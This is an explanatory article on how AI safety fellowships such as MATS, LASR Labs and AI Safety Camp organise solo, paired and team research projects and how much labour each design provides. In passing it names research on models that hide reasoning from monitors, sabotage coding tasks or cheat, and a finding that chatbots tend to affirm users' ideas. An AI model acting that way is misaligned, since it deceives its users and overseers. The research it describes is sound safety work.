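# Team and Individual Research Projects in AI Safety Fellowships

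## Individual, paired and team projects in AI safety fellowships

An AI safety fellowship is a program, usually about three months long, for people who want to research the risks of advanced AI. Each participant gets a project and an experienced adviser. Some programs pay a stipend and bring everyone into one office, while others run online, alongside a job or a degree. Participants range from undergraduates to people with doctorates in chemistry or physics, and many have not worked on AI safety before. They might test whether a language model can hide its reasoning from a monitor, prove theorems about rational agents, or write policy proposals.

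The programs have grown fast. MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars) announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its Summer 2026 cohort, up from 98 and 57 a year earlier. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs the part-time program SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

Programs variously call the people they admit scholars, participants, mentees or team members; "fellow" covers them all. A mentor is the experienced researcher who advises a project. Projects come in three designs:

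- In an individual project, one fellow does nearly all the work, with advice from a mentor.
- In a paired project, two fellows share the work, usually as equal contributors.
- In a team project, three or more fellows are jointly responsible for one output, such as a paper.

Individual, paired and team projects differ in who does the work and is responsible for the result. A fellow who shares an office and a weekly group meeting with ten others can still have an individual project.

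### Programs built on teams: LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is the clearest example of the team design. Its next round runs for 13 weeks, from 11 January to 9 April 2027, full-time and in person in London. Each fellow receives £15,000 for living costs. In the first week (week 0), fellows study and criticise a handful of candidate projects and say which they prefer, and staff then match them into teams of three or four. Each team spends the other 12 weeks writing one paper and submitting it as a preprint (a paper posted publicly without waiting for peer review), a workshop paper or a conference paper. A supervisor (LASR's term for a mentor) guides the research. Supervisors have usually come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and British universities.

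In a recruitment notice, LASR Labs contrasts itself with programs "structured around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration". It recommends itself to applicants who want the rigour of three or four people working full-time on a question, and who like being accountable to a group. The notice does not support these claims with any comparison to solo work.

AI Safety Camp (AISC) also puts people in teams, but it builds each team around a project lead, who proposes the project, picks the members and runs the work. The camp's 11th edition ran online for three months, from January to April 2026, with 27 public projects. Collaborators commit 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings. AISC's rules require leads to participate actively too and put in at least 10 hours a week. The camp's project proposal template gives the normal team size as three to five people, including the lead, but the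 camp accepts larger or smaller teams if the project needs them.

Unlike a LASR supervisor, an AISC lead is a member of the team, so a "team of three" may be a lead and two others. The lead may be only slightly more experienced than the others, since a year of doctoral study or one earlier AI safety research program is enough research experience to qualify. Even so, AISC expects the lead to step in if a teammate fails to do a delegated task that could hold up the whole project, such as scheduling meetings.

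AISC also lets the lead choose the form of the output, which can be a blog post, an academic paper, a code repository or a web tool. In some of the 2026 projects, the output is joint only in a loose sense. One lead, who goes by Dr Waku, planned a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, with each member contributing one or more scripts. Remmelt Ellen's project was a writers' circle for members to help one another draft critiques of AI firms. Members of teams like these share a channel or a purpose, but they may do much of the writing individually.

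### MATS: independent projects, with exceptions

The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley, with a second site in London. According to MATS, each fellow works on an independent research project with guidance from one or more mentors, and may collaborate with other fellows depending on the stream. A stream is a group of fellows admitted to work with one mentor, or a small set of mentors, on a shared research agenda.

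MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. Those who need more time can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

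Mentors may choose or help choose the topic of a fellow's independent project. In one MATS stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley that hosts MATS fellows, mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on the center's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Fellows choose their own projects in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a three-month placement in London on AI governance. Independent work can still involve collaboration. A typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, and most take on several projects during their stay.

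Two parts of MATS depart further from the individual design. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, has his fellows work in pairs. Each pair writes a paper and meets with him for 90 minutes a week. Pairing starts before final admission. For the January to March 2026 cohort, Nanda planned a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would go on to the 12-week program, based largely on that sprint.

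The other exception is what MATS calls the megastream, a coalition of mentors led from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try ideas before submitting preferences, and project assignments start in week 2. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, sometimes with co-mentors, and makes the main decisions at key milestones. Fellows meet weekly with the project's mentors and collaborators, and on some projects the peers also meet briefly every day without a mentor. This routine is closer to a LASR team's than to a lone fellow's, although MATS gives no standard number of fellows per megastream project.

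### How many fellows share a MATS project

MATS (2025) published the titles, fellows and mentors of the projects that the 98 fellows in its Summer 2025 cohort presented at the end of the program. A rough count that leaves out repeat entries for talks and remote sessions gives 71 research posters. Of these, 57 have one fellow's name on them, 10 have two and 4 have three.

| Research track | Posters | One fellow | Two fellows | Three fellows |
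|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance & Strategy | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Oversight & Control | 21 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Security | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All tracks | 71 | 57 | 10 | 4 |

Four in five projects were individual, but 32 of the 88 fellows named on posters, a little over a third, had their name on a shared one. All 14 shared posters came from three tracks (evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control), where most of the work consists of experiments on language models. The 25 posters on agency, governance and security had one name each. Nanda's four posters were all by pairs and make up most of the pairs in interpretability.

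The count of 57 solo projects is probably too high. MATS wrote that every fellow contributed to the poster session, but ten of the 98 fellows are not named on any poster, and some of them may have been unnamed partners on posters counted as individual. If each of the ten had worked on a different one of those posters, the count would drop to 47. The naming is also inconsistent, as a project on whether reasoning models can control their written chains of thought lists one fellow for its talk and three for its poster.

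Some of the solo posters also overlapped. Victor Gillioz and Ariana Azarbal, both mentored by Alex Turner, each presented a poster on the same technique, which reduces a model's cheating by using one prompt to generate the training data and a different one when training on it. Adam Karvonen is the only author listed on his poster, but part of it describes a protocol he developed with fellows from the security track.

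The megastream is hard to see in these data. MATS now gives Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger as examples of mentors who pitch projects there. In Summer 2025 they had four posters between them, each with a single fellow's name. It is unclear from this count whether joint work under these mentors has become more common since then, or whether the fellows' collaborators were from outside MATS and so would not appear in a list of MATS fellows.

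### SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program

SPAR mentors propose a project, choose their own mentees and decide how many to supervise, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. Each mentee works 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. SPAR's earlier guidance for mentors allowed as few as one mentee and set no strict upper limit. Kairos counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in Fall 2025, an average of just under four per project. This suggests that the typical SPAR project is a team project, though the average doesn't show how many mentees worked alone.

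The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and work closely with their mentors to shape it. Anthropic does not publish how many fellows share a project, so the program is hard to classify as individual, paired or team-based.

### Working time behind each project

Team size is a poor measure of the effort behind a project unless the hours worked are also known. The table therefore compares the formats above in person-weeks, each equal to 40 hours of work by one person. It counts full-time as 40 hours a week and three months as 13 weeks, and it excludes week 0 of LASR Labs, when teams have not yet formed.

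| Program and design | Fellows per project | Time per fellow | Person-weeks per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, team | 3–4 | 12 weeks full-time | 36–48 |
| AI Safety Camp, team | 3–5, including the lead | 13 weeks at 10 hours | 10–16 |
| MATS, individual | 1 | 10–12 weeks full-time | 10–12 |
| MATS, paired | 2 | 10–12 weeks full-time | 20–24 |
| MATS, team | 3 | 10–12 weeks full-time | 30–36 |
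| SPAR, average project | about 4 | 13 weeks at 5–20 hours | 6–25 |

These figures are closer to upper limits than to measurements. MATS fellows spend some of their time choosing a topic (in the megastream, the first week), and everyone spends some at talks and workshops. However, an AISC lead may put in more than the minimum, and a MATS fellow who extends for another six months has far more time for a paper than the table shows.

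The programs differ widely in how much labor goes into each project. An AISC team of four has about 13 person-weeks, roughly as much as a single MATS fellow, and its weekly meetings come out of the ten hours each member works per week. A LASR team of four has 48 person-weeks. If LASR teams produce more polished papers than AISC teams, team size cannot be the reason, because both programs form teams of about the same size. A LASR paper also has three or four times as much labor behind it as a solo MATS fellow's paper, so a better paper would not by itself show that teamwork made anyone more productive.

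## Deciding how many people a project needs

Four full-time fellows provide 48 person-weeks of labour over 12 weeks, however the organiser groups them. Four individual projects get 12 person-weeks each, two paired projects get 24 each, and one team project gets all 48. Putting more people on each project allows bigger projects, but the program can run fewer of them and may produce fewer papers.

A team makes sense when a project needs more work than one fellow can do during the program. If a study needs 30 person-weeks of experiments, four fellows each working alone for 12 weeks will end the program with four unfinished studies. Giving a fellow more time can also provide the extra work. A MATS fellow who works alone for 12 weeks and then gets a six-month extension puts in about 38 person-weeks, slightly more than the 36 of a LASR team of three. Organisers who can offer extensions therefore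 need teams less than those whose fellows all leave on the last day.

Part-time programs have much less choice about team size. One AI Safety Camp member may contribute just over three person-weeks in three months, which is very little for a research paper, and a whole team provides only about as much labour as one full-time fellow.

### The advice not to write a first paper alone

Some newcomers to AI safety plan to write a first paper alone, either before applying to fellowships or after MATS rejects them. A course facilitator who meets many such people argued on the forum LessWrong that they should join a part-time program such as SPAR instead.

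The facilitator began the argument with the author lists at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, where most papers had four or more authors and very few had one or two. The facilitator then estimated that a typical four-author paper takes about four months, with a senior scientist working 2 to 5 hours a week and the other three authors each working 15 to 20 hours a week. One person would supposedly need about six months of full-time work to do the same.

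Six months of work for one person is a fair estimate, though towards the upper end of the range. The four authors together put in 47 to 65 hours a week for 17 weeks, which comes to between 800 and 1,100 hours, or 20 to 28 person-weeks. That is four and a half to six and a half months for one person. The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic, because the hours are one person's guess and an author list doesn't show how much labour a paper needed.

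If the guess is right, a full-time pair can do about enough work in 12 weeks for a conference paper. A solo fellow can do about half that and would have to choose a smaller project or get an extension. A LASR team has more than enough labour, and most AI Safety Camp teams have too little.

The facilitator gave several other reasons to join a team:

- A mentor can point to a problem that is both important and solvable, which a junior researcher usually can't do yet.
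- Mentors and teammates notice within days when someone is reinventing the wheel.
- A paper may need engineering, theory, experimental design and writing, and few newcomers have all of these skills.
- Research judgement is easier to pick up from a senior scientist than by trial and error.
- Weekly calls create obligations, and a soloist who gets stuck can easily give up.

Most of this compares a team that has a mentor with a soloist who doesn't. Someone deciding whether to apply to SPAR may face that choice, but fellowship organisers don't, because fellows with individual projects have mentors too. When both have a mentor, the points about problem choice and research judgement mostly no longer apply. The remaining differences are the amount of labour, the range of skills, and daily contact with people who know the project.

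The facilitator briefly considered a solo researcher who approaches a senior scientist directly, and still expected a fellowship to be better on average. One to three hours of advice a week would not supply the missing labour, skills or motivation. But this researcher also lacks the cohort, research manager and closing symposium that a solo MATS fellow has. The post included no success rates for solo or team papers, so the "very low" odds for the solo researcher are an impression, though a plausible one.

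### Stretching a mentor's time

Mentors are scarcer than applicants, and team projects save mentors time because teammates share meetings. In Neel Nanda's stream, eight fellows form four pairs, and each pair meets him for 90 minutes a week, which takes 6 hours of his week. If all eight worked alone and had meetings of the same length, it would take 12. Over a 12-week program, the difference is 72 hours.

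Pairing fellows on a project halves the mentor's time per fellow, but it doesn't halve the useful advice each one gets. Nanda describes his main contribution as lending fellows his "research taste": choosing a good problem, knowing when to abandon a dead end, and designing an experiment that can settle a hypothesis. These skills take a long time to learn but little time to apply. When he spots a flaw in a pair's experiment, both fellows can use the advice. Advice about one person's habits or career is specific to that person, so each fellow gets half as much of it.

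How much mentor time shared projects save depends on the alternative. Meeting eight fellows separately for an hour each, the MATS minimum, would take 8 hours, only 2 more than Nanda's pairs. Mentors can also discuss several individual projects in one meeting. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability, offers his fellows one hour a week in group meetings. A stream on the theory of agents combines an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting, which would take 10 hours for eight fellows. A mentor who is short of time can therefore hold group meetings instead of making fellows share a project, although the advice is less useful to fellows whose project isn't being discussed.

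AI Safety Camp saves more mentor time because it doesn't depend on established mentors. Its organisers have argued that MATS draws on a small pool of well-known researchers and leaves out dozens of others who could guide newcomers. The camp takes open applications from people who want to lead a project. Leads get help with a project they already want to do, and in return spend far more time on it than a senior mentor would. The 2026 edition had 27 projects at 10 hours a week each, so its leads committed at least 270 hours a week in total.

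Inexperienced leads may misdirect inexperienced teams. The organisers answer that leading one planned project is easier than general mentoring. Each lead must write a project plan, which the organisers help with where necessary and publish in enough detail for applicants to judge. This should catch plans that make no sense, but it is less likely to catch a sensible plan for a question that an expert would know to be a dead end. The organisers filter lightly because they want people to try unusual ideas. The arrangement also only works with teams, because the lead benefits by getting help with the project.

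### Experiments on group size

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for decades, mostly on puzzles. The results depend heavily on which individuals the group is compared with. A group of four can beat the average person working alone and still do worse than the best of four people working separately. The second comparison is closer to the organiser's problem, because four fellows on individual projects will produce four results, including the best one.

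Laughlin and colleagues (2006) used this stricter benchmark in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*. Ten letters stood for ten numbers in an unknown order, and participants had to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters. For instance, if A is 6, B is 7, C is 1 and D is 3, the answer to A + B is CD. They then guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right. Individuals and groups of two to five each solved two problems.

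Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than pairs and than the best of an equal number of individuals, but did not differ from one another. The researchers concluded that three people are "necessary and sufficient" to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) similarly found that trios did better on similar code puzzles than pairs, people working alone, and the best individuals.

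*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that, on creative tasks, human teams of six scored slightly lower on creativity than teams of three (0.142 against 0.155), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The larger teams' ideas were somewhat more useful.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Abdullah Almaatouq, Mohammed Alsobay, Ming Yin and Duncan Watts asked when a group is worth having. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms. Each student got a different benefit from each room, and participants tried to maximise the total benefit while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The researchers could make the problem harder by adding students, rooms or rules, without otherwise changing the task.

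According to Watts, 1,200 people first did a series of these tasks alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to solve similar tasks either alone or in groups of three that communicated only by text chat. The main outcome was efficiency, which MIT Sloan's *When two heads aren't better than one* describes as the relationship between the time a task took and how good the result was. Individuals were more efficient on simple tasks, and groups on complex ones.

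On complex tasks, groups beat even their most efficient members because they worked faster. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of the study, the groups' solutions got worse as the tasks grew more complex, but their gain in speed outweighed the loss in quality. A fellowship organiser with a fixed closing date may value speed because it determines whether a paper gets finished. Speed matters less to an organiser who wants the best possible paper from a fellow who can stay for another six months.

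Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, repeated the room-assignment task with trios on video calls. On easy tasks, trios earned 100% of the available points and individuals earned 94%. On hard tasks, trios earned 90% and individuals again earned 94%, but that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. I would not put much weight on this reversal of the earlier result.

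The researchers planned for 152 participants and analysed results from 85. Each group condition had 21 people working in seven trios, but the researchers counted each person as a separate result.

### How far puzzles resemble research

*The Task Space*, a much broader experiment, shows that generalising from one puzzle is risky. Its 1,231 participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%. Depending on the task, they did from three times worse to 60% better than that best individual.

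Harder tasks did not consistently favour groups either. The room-assignment result held when groups were compared with an average individual. In a game of Whac-a-Mole, though, the groups' advantage shrank as the game got harder.

Groups did best on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer. Once one member unscrambles an anagram, the others can see that the answer is right. Groups also did relatively well on creative tasks and tasks they could split into parts. They did worse when nobody could be sure whether a solution would work. For example, they had a clear advantage at constructing words from letters but not at writing advertisements, where members could argue about whether a slogan was appealing.

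In a research project, teammates can check whether a proof is valid or whether code reproduces a result, and they can divide up a large set of experiments. They can't easily check whether a question is worth three months of work, or whether an odd result is a discovery or a distraction. If the laboratory pattern holds for research, a team should help more with carrying out a project than with choosing its direction.

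These experimental results may not carry over to fellowship projects. *The Task Space* covers short, self-contained tasks that people can do with minimal training, and warns that work in organisations is rarely like that. Fellows have weeks to learn each other's strengths, rather than the minutes that strangers have in an experiment, but a three-month project also gives misunderstandings much more time to build up. Experiments like these are decent evidence that a fourth or fifth person can add little, but weak evidence about how many people a particular paper needs.

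### AI agents and the best team size

Fellows can now use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, to do much of the implementation that used to justify an extra person.

The best-known experiment on AI and teamwork, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), predates these agents. In a one-day online workshop in 2024, professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them.

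The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people. Its estimates compare each group with individuals who had no AI:

| Condition | Gain in average quality (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

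With AI, a second person added almost nothing to average quality. Pairs with AI produced top proposals about 15% of the time, roughly twice the rate for individuals with AI, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. But pairs had no advantage per person, because two individuals working separately with AI would also have had about a 15% chance (1 − 0.923²) of producing at least one top proposal.

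One finding suggests that a human partner still helps. Participants came up with five ideas each and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% of the time for people using AI. The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to affirm its user's ideas, whereas a colleague may object. A fellow choosing between research directions could benefit more from a colleague's objection in week 2 than from extra help with the work.

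Generating product ideas for a day is very different from running experiments for three months, and GPT-4 was far weaker than current agents. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a fellowship project. One engineer with four AI agents delivered a software project that the company had scoped for four people, in half the planned time and so with an eighth of the planned labour. This is a single case, and the comparison is with a plan rather than a real team of four. The engineer was senior and knew the company well, and the researchers conclude that the availability of this knowledge and of clear specifications limited the work more than the AI did. Many fellows are new to the field and have neither the knowledge nor clear specifications.

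*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect smaller teams. It models a project as a long series of decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones, but a person has to specify the novel ones, check the output and correct mistakes. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision but don't eliminate it. In one simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a stronger agent cut human effort by more than half. Liang also argues that the best team size falls as agents improve, because each person produces more work that teammates have to coordinate.

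A simple sum shows how this could affect a fellowship. Suppose a project needs *H* weeks of human work that *n* fellows can split evenly, and each teammate costs every fellow *k* weeks of coordination. The project then takes *H*/*n* + *k*(*n* − 1) weeks. Take 24 person-weeks, the middle of the estimate for a conference paper, and assume that *k* is one week:

| Fellows | Weeks to finish without agents | Weeks to finish if agents halve the human work |
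|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

Without agents, the smallest team that can finish within 12 weeks has three people. If agents halve the human work, one fellow can just about finish in that time. The amount of coordination work is an assumption, and real work never splits this evenly, but the conclusion that agents reduce the team size needed doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

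Programs could also keep their teams and attempt bigger projects. LASR Labs seems to be doing this, since it offers fellows guidance on automating research and still plans teams of three or four for 2027. Whether that is wise depends on how much of a bigger project is routine. Agents can run an experiment on twenty models instead of two, but somebody still has to decide whether the experiment measures the right thing. None of these studies compares solo fellows with teams when both have current agents, so the case for shrinking fellowship teams rests on a model, one company's project and an experiment with an old chatbot.

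### Projects that suit one, two or four people

An individual project suits work that is hard to divide, such as a theoretical argument or a policy proposal, because a second person would have to understand most of the reasoning before contributing. It also suits a small, well-defined experiment that a fellow can specify and a coding agent can mostly build. For example, a fellow testing whether one monitoring method catches one kind of deception may not need a partner if a mentor regularly looks at the results.

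A project of about 20 to 25 person-weeks suits two people when interpreting the results matters as much as producing them. In an interpretability study, one fellow can look for other explanations of a result that the other has found. Pairs also make sense when a mentor has little time or when a project needs two kinds of expertise. A test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice might need a biologist and a machine learning engineer.

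A project for four full-time people needs several large parts that they can work on at the same time and check against each other. A new benchmark is a good candidate because one fellow can write the tasks, another can build the scoring system, a third can run the models, and a fourth can recruit people to provide a human baseline. If an organiser can't say what the fourth person would do in week 3, three people are probably enough.

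## Forming a team and dividing the work

A bad match between teammates is hard to undo in a three-month program, because a team that splits up in week 5 has already used more than a third of its time. LASR Labs and the Anthropic-led megastream at MATS form teams around projects. AI Safety Camp and Neel Nanda's MATS stream put more effort into choosing the people.

### Starting from the project

Applicants to LASR Labs pass a skills assessment and an interview before they know their project or teammates. Staff form the teams at the end of week 0, based on the preferences fellows state after studying the candidate projects.

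Week 0 is partly meant to train fellows to judge which projects are promising, a skill that often takes years to learn. It also ensures that everyone has questioned their plan before they start work on it. The main risk is that fellows say which projects they want but not whom they want to work with. If nine fellows want the same project, at least five will be disappointed, and staff may have to choose between giving people what they want and giving each team someone who can build the experiments. A week together gives staff some idea of who gets on, but evaluating proposals is a weak test of how people work together when the code breaks.

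The MATS megastream lets fellows try projects for about a week before they choose. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, they submit one application to the whole group of mentors and can name the ones they prefer. Once admitted, they can choose from the researchers' pitches and also pitch their own projects.

A fellow who spends two days on a project's first experiment may discover that the data are unusable, which nobody could tell from the pitch. But a trial week is only long enough to try two or three ideas out of dozens. It probably favours well-known mentors and projects that give quick results. Fellows may also get conflicting advice on projects with co-mentors. The trial takes up about a tenth of a 10-week program, a slightly larger share than week 0 takes at LASR.

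### Starting from the people

AI Safety Camp (AISC) forms its teams before the program opens, so members lose no project time. The timetable for the 2026 edition was:

1. Would-be project leads applied by 28 September. Everyone who applied on time could have at least one call with an organiser about the proposal.
2. Leads had until 19 October to improve their plans. The organisers judged the revised version on how it would make AI safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead had the skills and commitment.
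3. The camp published the accepted plans on 25 October, and people could apply to join the teams until 16 November.
4. Leads reviewed the applications and chose their members by 21 December.
5. The program opened on the weekend of 10 January.

The project lead has five weeks between the last two deadlines before Christmas to interview promising applicants. Members know what they are signing up for, and the lead can look for skills the project lacks. However, the team depends heavily on the lead, who may never have hired anyone. The lead may pick people with similar backgrounds, or be impressed by a well-written application from someone who has overestimated their free time. Interviews should therefore cover applicants' other commitments from January to April as well as their skills.

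Candidates for Nanda's stream do research in pairs during a two-week sprint that largely decides admission. Before the sprint for the January 2026 program, candidates spent three weeks preparing part-time, including short projects with one another. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), the summer round kept the five-week online phase, from 2 February to 6 March.

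The sprint gives good evidence of how someone works with a partner, but it takes a lot of time. A two-week sprint for 32 people takes 64 person-weeks, two-thirds of the 96 that eight fellows then spend on the main 12-week program. A strong candidate with a weak partner may also be rejected, because the mentor sees one joint project and has to guess who did what. Candidates also have to cooperate while competing for places, which some find very stressful.

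Some applicants who miss out still benefit from the sprint. Arthur Conmy explains in his MATS listing that he interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. Nanda has also said that he helped eight to ten unsuccessful candidates in an earlier cohort write papers based on their sprints. An organiser with less money could adapt the sprint by giving fellows two short tasks with different partners in the first week.

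### The cost of coordination

Coordination overhead is the time teammates spend on meetings, messages, handovers and merging work instead of research. It grows with team size partly because more pairs of people may need to keep in touch. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice.

| Team size | Pairwise links | Links per person |
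|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

Going from three people to five adds two-thirds more labour but raises the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from three to ten. Some pairs have little to discuss because their parts of the project barely overlap, and a group meeting lets everyone coordinate at once.

Meetings are the easiest part of a team's overhead to add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a full-time team of four has a 15-minute check-in every day, an hour a week with its mentor and an hour a week of planning. Each person then spends 3.25 hours a week in meetings, about 8% of their time. Over 12 weeks, that adds up to 156 person-hours, or almost 4 of the team's 48 person-weeks. A solo fellow would also meet the mentor, so only 2.25 of the 3.25 weekly hours come from working as a team.

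Coordination takes up a larger share of a part-time team's hours. If each member has 10 hours a week, a one-hour team meeting and an hour of smaller calls take 20% of everyone's time. For a team of four, that is 2.6 of its 13 person-weeks, not counting time spent answering messages or fixing conflicts between versions of the code. Such a team could replace some calls with written updates and save its weekly meeting for decisions.

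Cutting coordination as far as possible would be a mistake. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Those that coordinated more tended to produce more new knowledge, tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators mattered most. Collaborations that spanned more universities coordinated less and had fewer of these outcomes, and the lower coordination statistically explained the gap.

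The two researchers had earlier studied 62 collaborations. Their results appear in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from an evolutionary biology centre. Projects with more disciplines reported as many successes as the others, but projects with more universities reported fewer. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this problem slightly.

These results suggest that mixed backgrounds are a smaller problem for fellowship teams than distance, and that an online team needs a clearer division of tasks than one that shares an office. The evidence is indirect, because well-run groups may both coordinate more and do better research, and universities differ in rules and incentives as well as location. AISC members live far apart, but they don't have to reconcile the demands of several institutions on one grant.

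### Adding people to a late project

Adding a fellow to a team that has fallen behind often doesn't help it catch up. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, explained why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A project's cost is proportional to the number of people multiplied by the months they work, but its progress isn't. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a task without communicating, as when they reap wheat. On other tasks, each newcomer needs training, and communicating with more people takes time.

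Brooks argued that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people are due to finish 12 person-months of work in four months, but they take two months to reach the milestone planned for the first. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 person-months of work remain and there are two months left, so the manager needs 4.5 people and adds two. One of the original three spends the next month training them. Only the other two make progress, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people to do in the final month. The team must also divide the work again, discard some of what it has done and test more. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if nobody had joined.

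He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and timing does matter. Suppose a new fellow needs two weeks to learn a project and takes up one week of a teammate's time. The team gains three person-weeks if the newcomer arrives with six weeks left, minus whatever it loses by dividing the work again, but it loses one person-week if the newcomer arrives with two weeks left.

Data from open-source software mostly support Brooks on the drawbacks of larger teams. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues examined more than 100,000 developers across 201 projects and found that individual productivity fell as teams grew. Changes in who edited whose code could explain the decline. Gote and colleagues attributed other researchers' opposite findings to problems such as unsuitable projects in the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) reports that productivity also fell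 with team size when researchers repeated the analysis with four different data-extraction tools.

These results are weak evidence about whether a team should have three people or four, because only 19 of the 201 projects had between two and four developers, while some had hundreds. A larger team may also produce more overall even if each person produces less.

Brooks recommended either setting a realistic new date or trimming the task carefully. Most fellowships can't move the closing date, so trimming is usually the better option. He warned that if the team doesn't decide what to trim, it will trim the task anyway through hasty design and incomplete testing. In a research paper, this could mean missing baselines and an experiment that nobody has repeated.

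### Splitting a paper into parallel parts

Brooks argued that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people a project can use. At the 2023 AI Safety Camp, Koen Holtman and seven participants drafted text for European safety standards on high-risk AI. They could write separate pieces on different topics, and they concluded that the process could scale to more people (AI Safety Camp, 2023).

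When a team divides its work, someone still has to combine the parts. Linda Linsefors led four people in a review of how human values arise in the brain, organised by biological level. When the camp ended, the team still had studies to read and results to integrate, and expected to need a few more months.

Experimental papers are harder to split because the parts depend on one another. Imagine a team of four testing whether one AI model can catch another that sabotages a coding task. It needs infrastructure (the shared code that runs the models and scores the results), the main experiments, baselines (simpler methods to compare against) and a written paper. If three people wait for the fourth to finish the infrastructure, the team loses weeks. They can avoid this by agreeing on the format of the data and results in the first few days, so that each can start with a small or made-up sample.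 One possible plan for 12 weeks is:

| Part | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Get one model running on ten examples | Add models and automate scoring | Rerun the main results from a clean copy |
| Main experiments | Read and score 20 outputs by hand | Run the full tests | Run follow-ups that the draft shows are missing |
| Baselines | List the simplest rival methods | Run them on the same examples | Check that each had a fair chance |
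| Writing | Draft the main claim and sketch empty graphs | Write the introduction and review earlier work | Assemble and edit the paper |

Each person should write the methods for their own part, because the main writer won't know why a teammate excluded certain examples. The main writer should also run some of the experiments, or they will leave the program with little experience of doing so.

A team should combine the parts of its project early. For software, Brooks allowed a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. In a 12-week project, that would be four, two and six weeks. A research team shouldn't copy these proportions, which leave no time for exploring new techniques, but his reason for the long testing period still applies. Problems with fitting the parts together tend to appear near the end, when the team has no time to fix them.

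A team can also divide a paper by question, with each fellow building, running and writing up a separate experiment. This needs fewer handovers, and coding agents make it more practical for people who aren't strong engineers. However, a team of four risks ending up with four incompatible codebases and four short papers.

Research teams in general seem to be moving towards less overlap between members' work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analysed statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, and each person covered a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before, which describes most fellowship teams. The timing doesn't prove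 that AI caused the change, and Bianchini and Coroama did not test whether it improved the papers.

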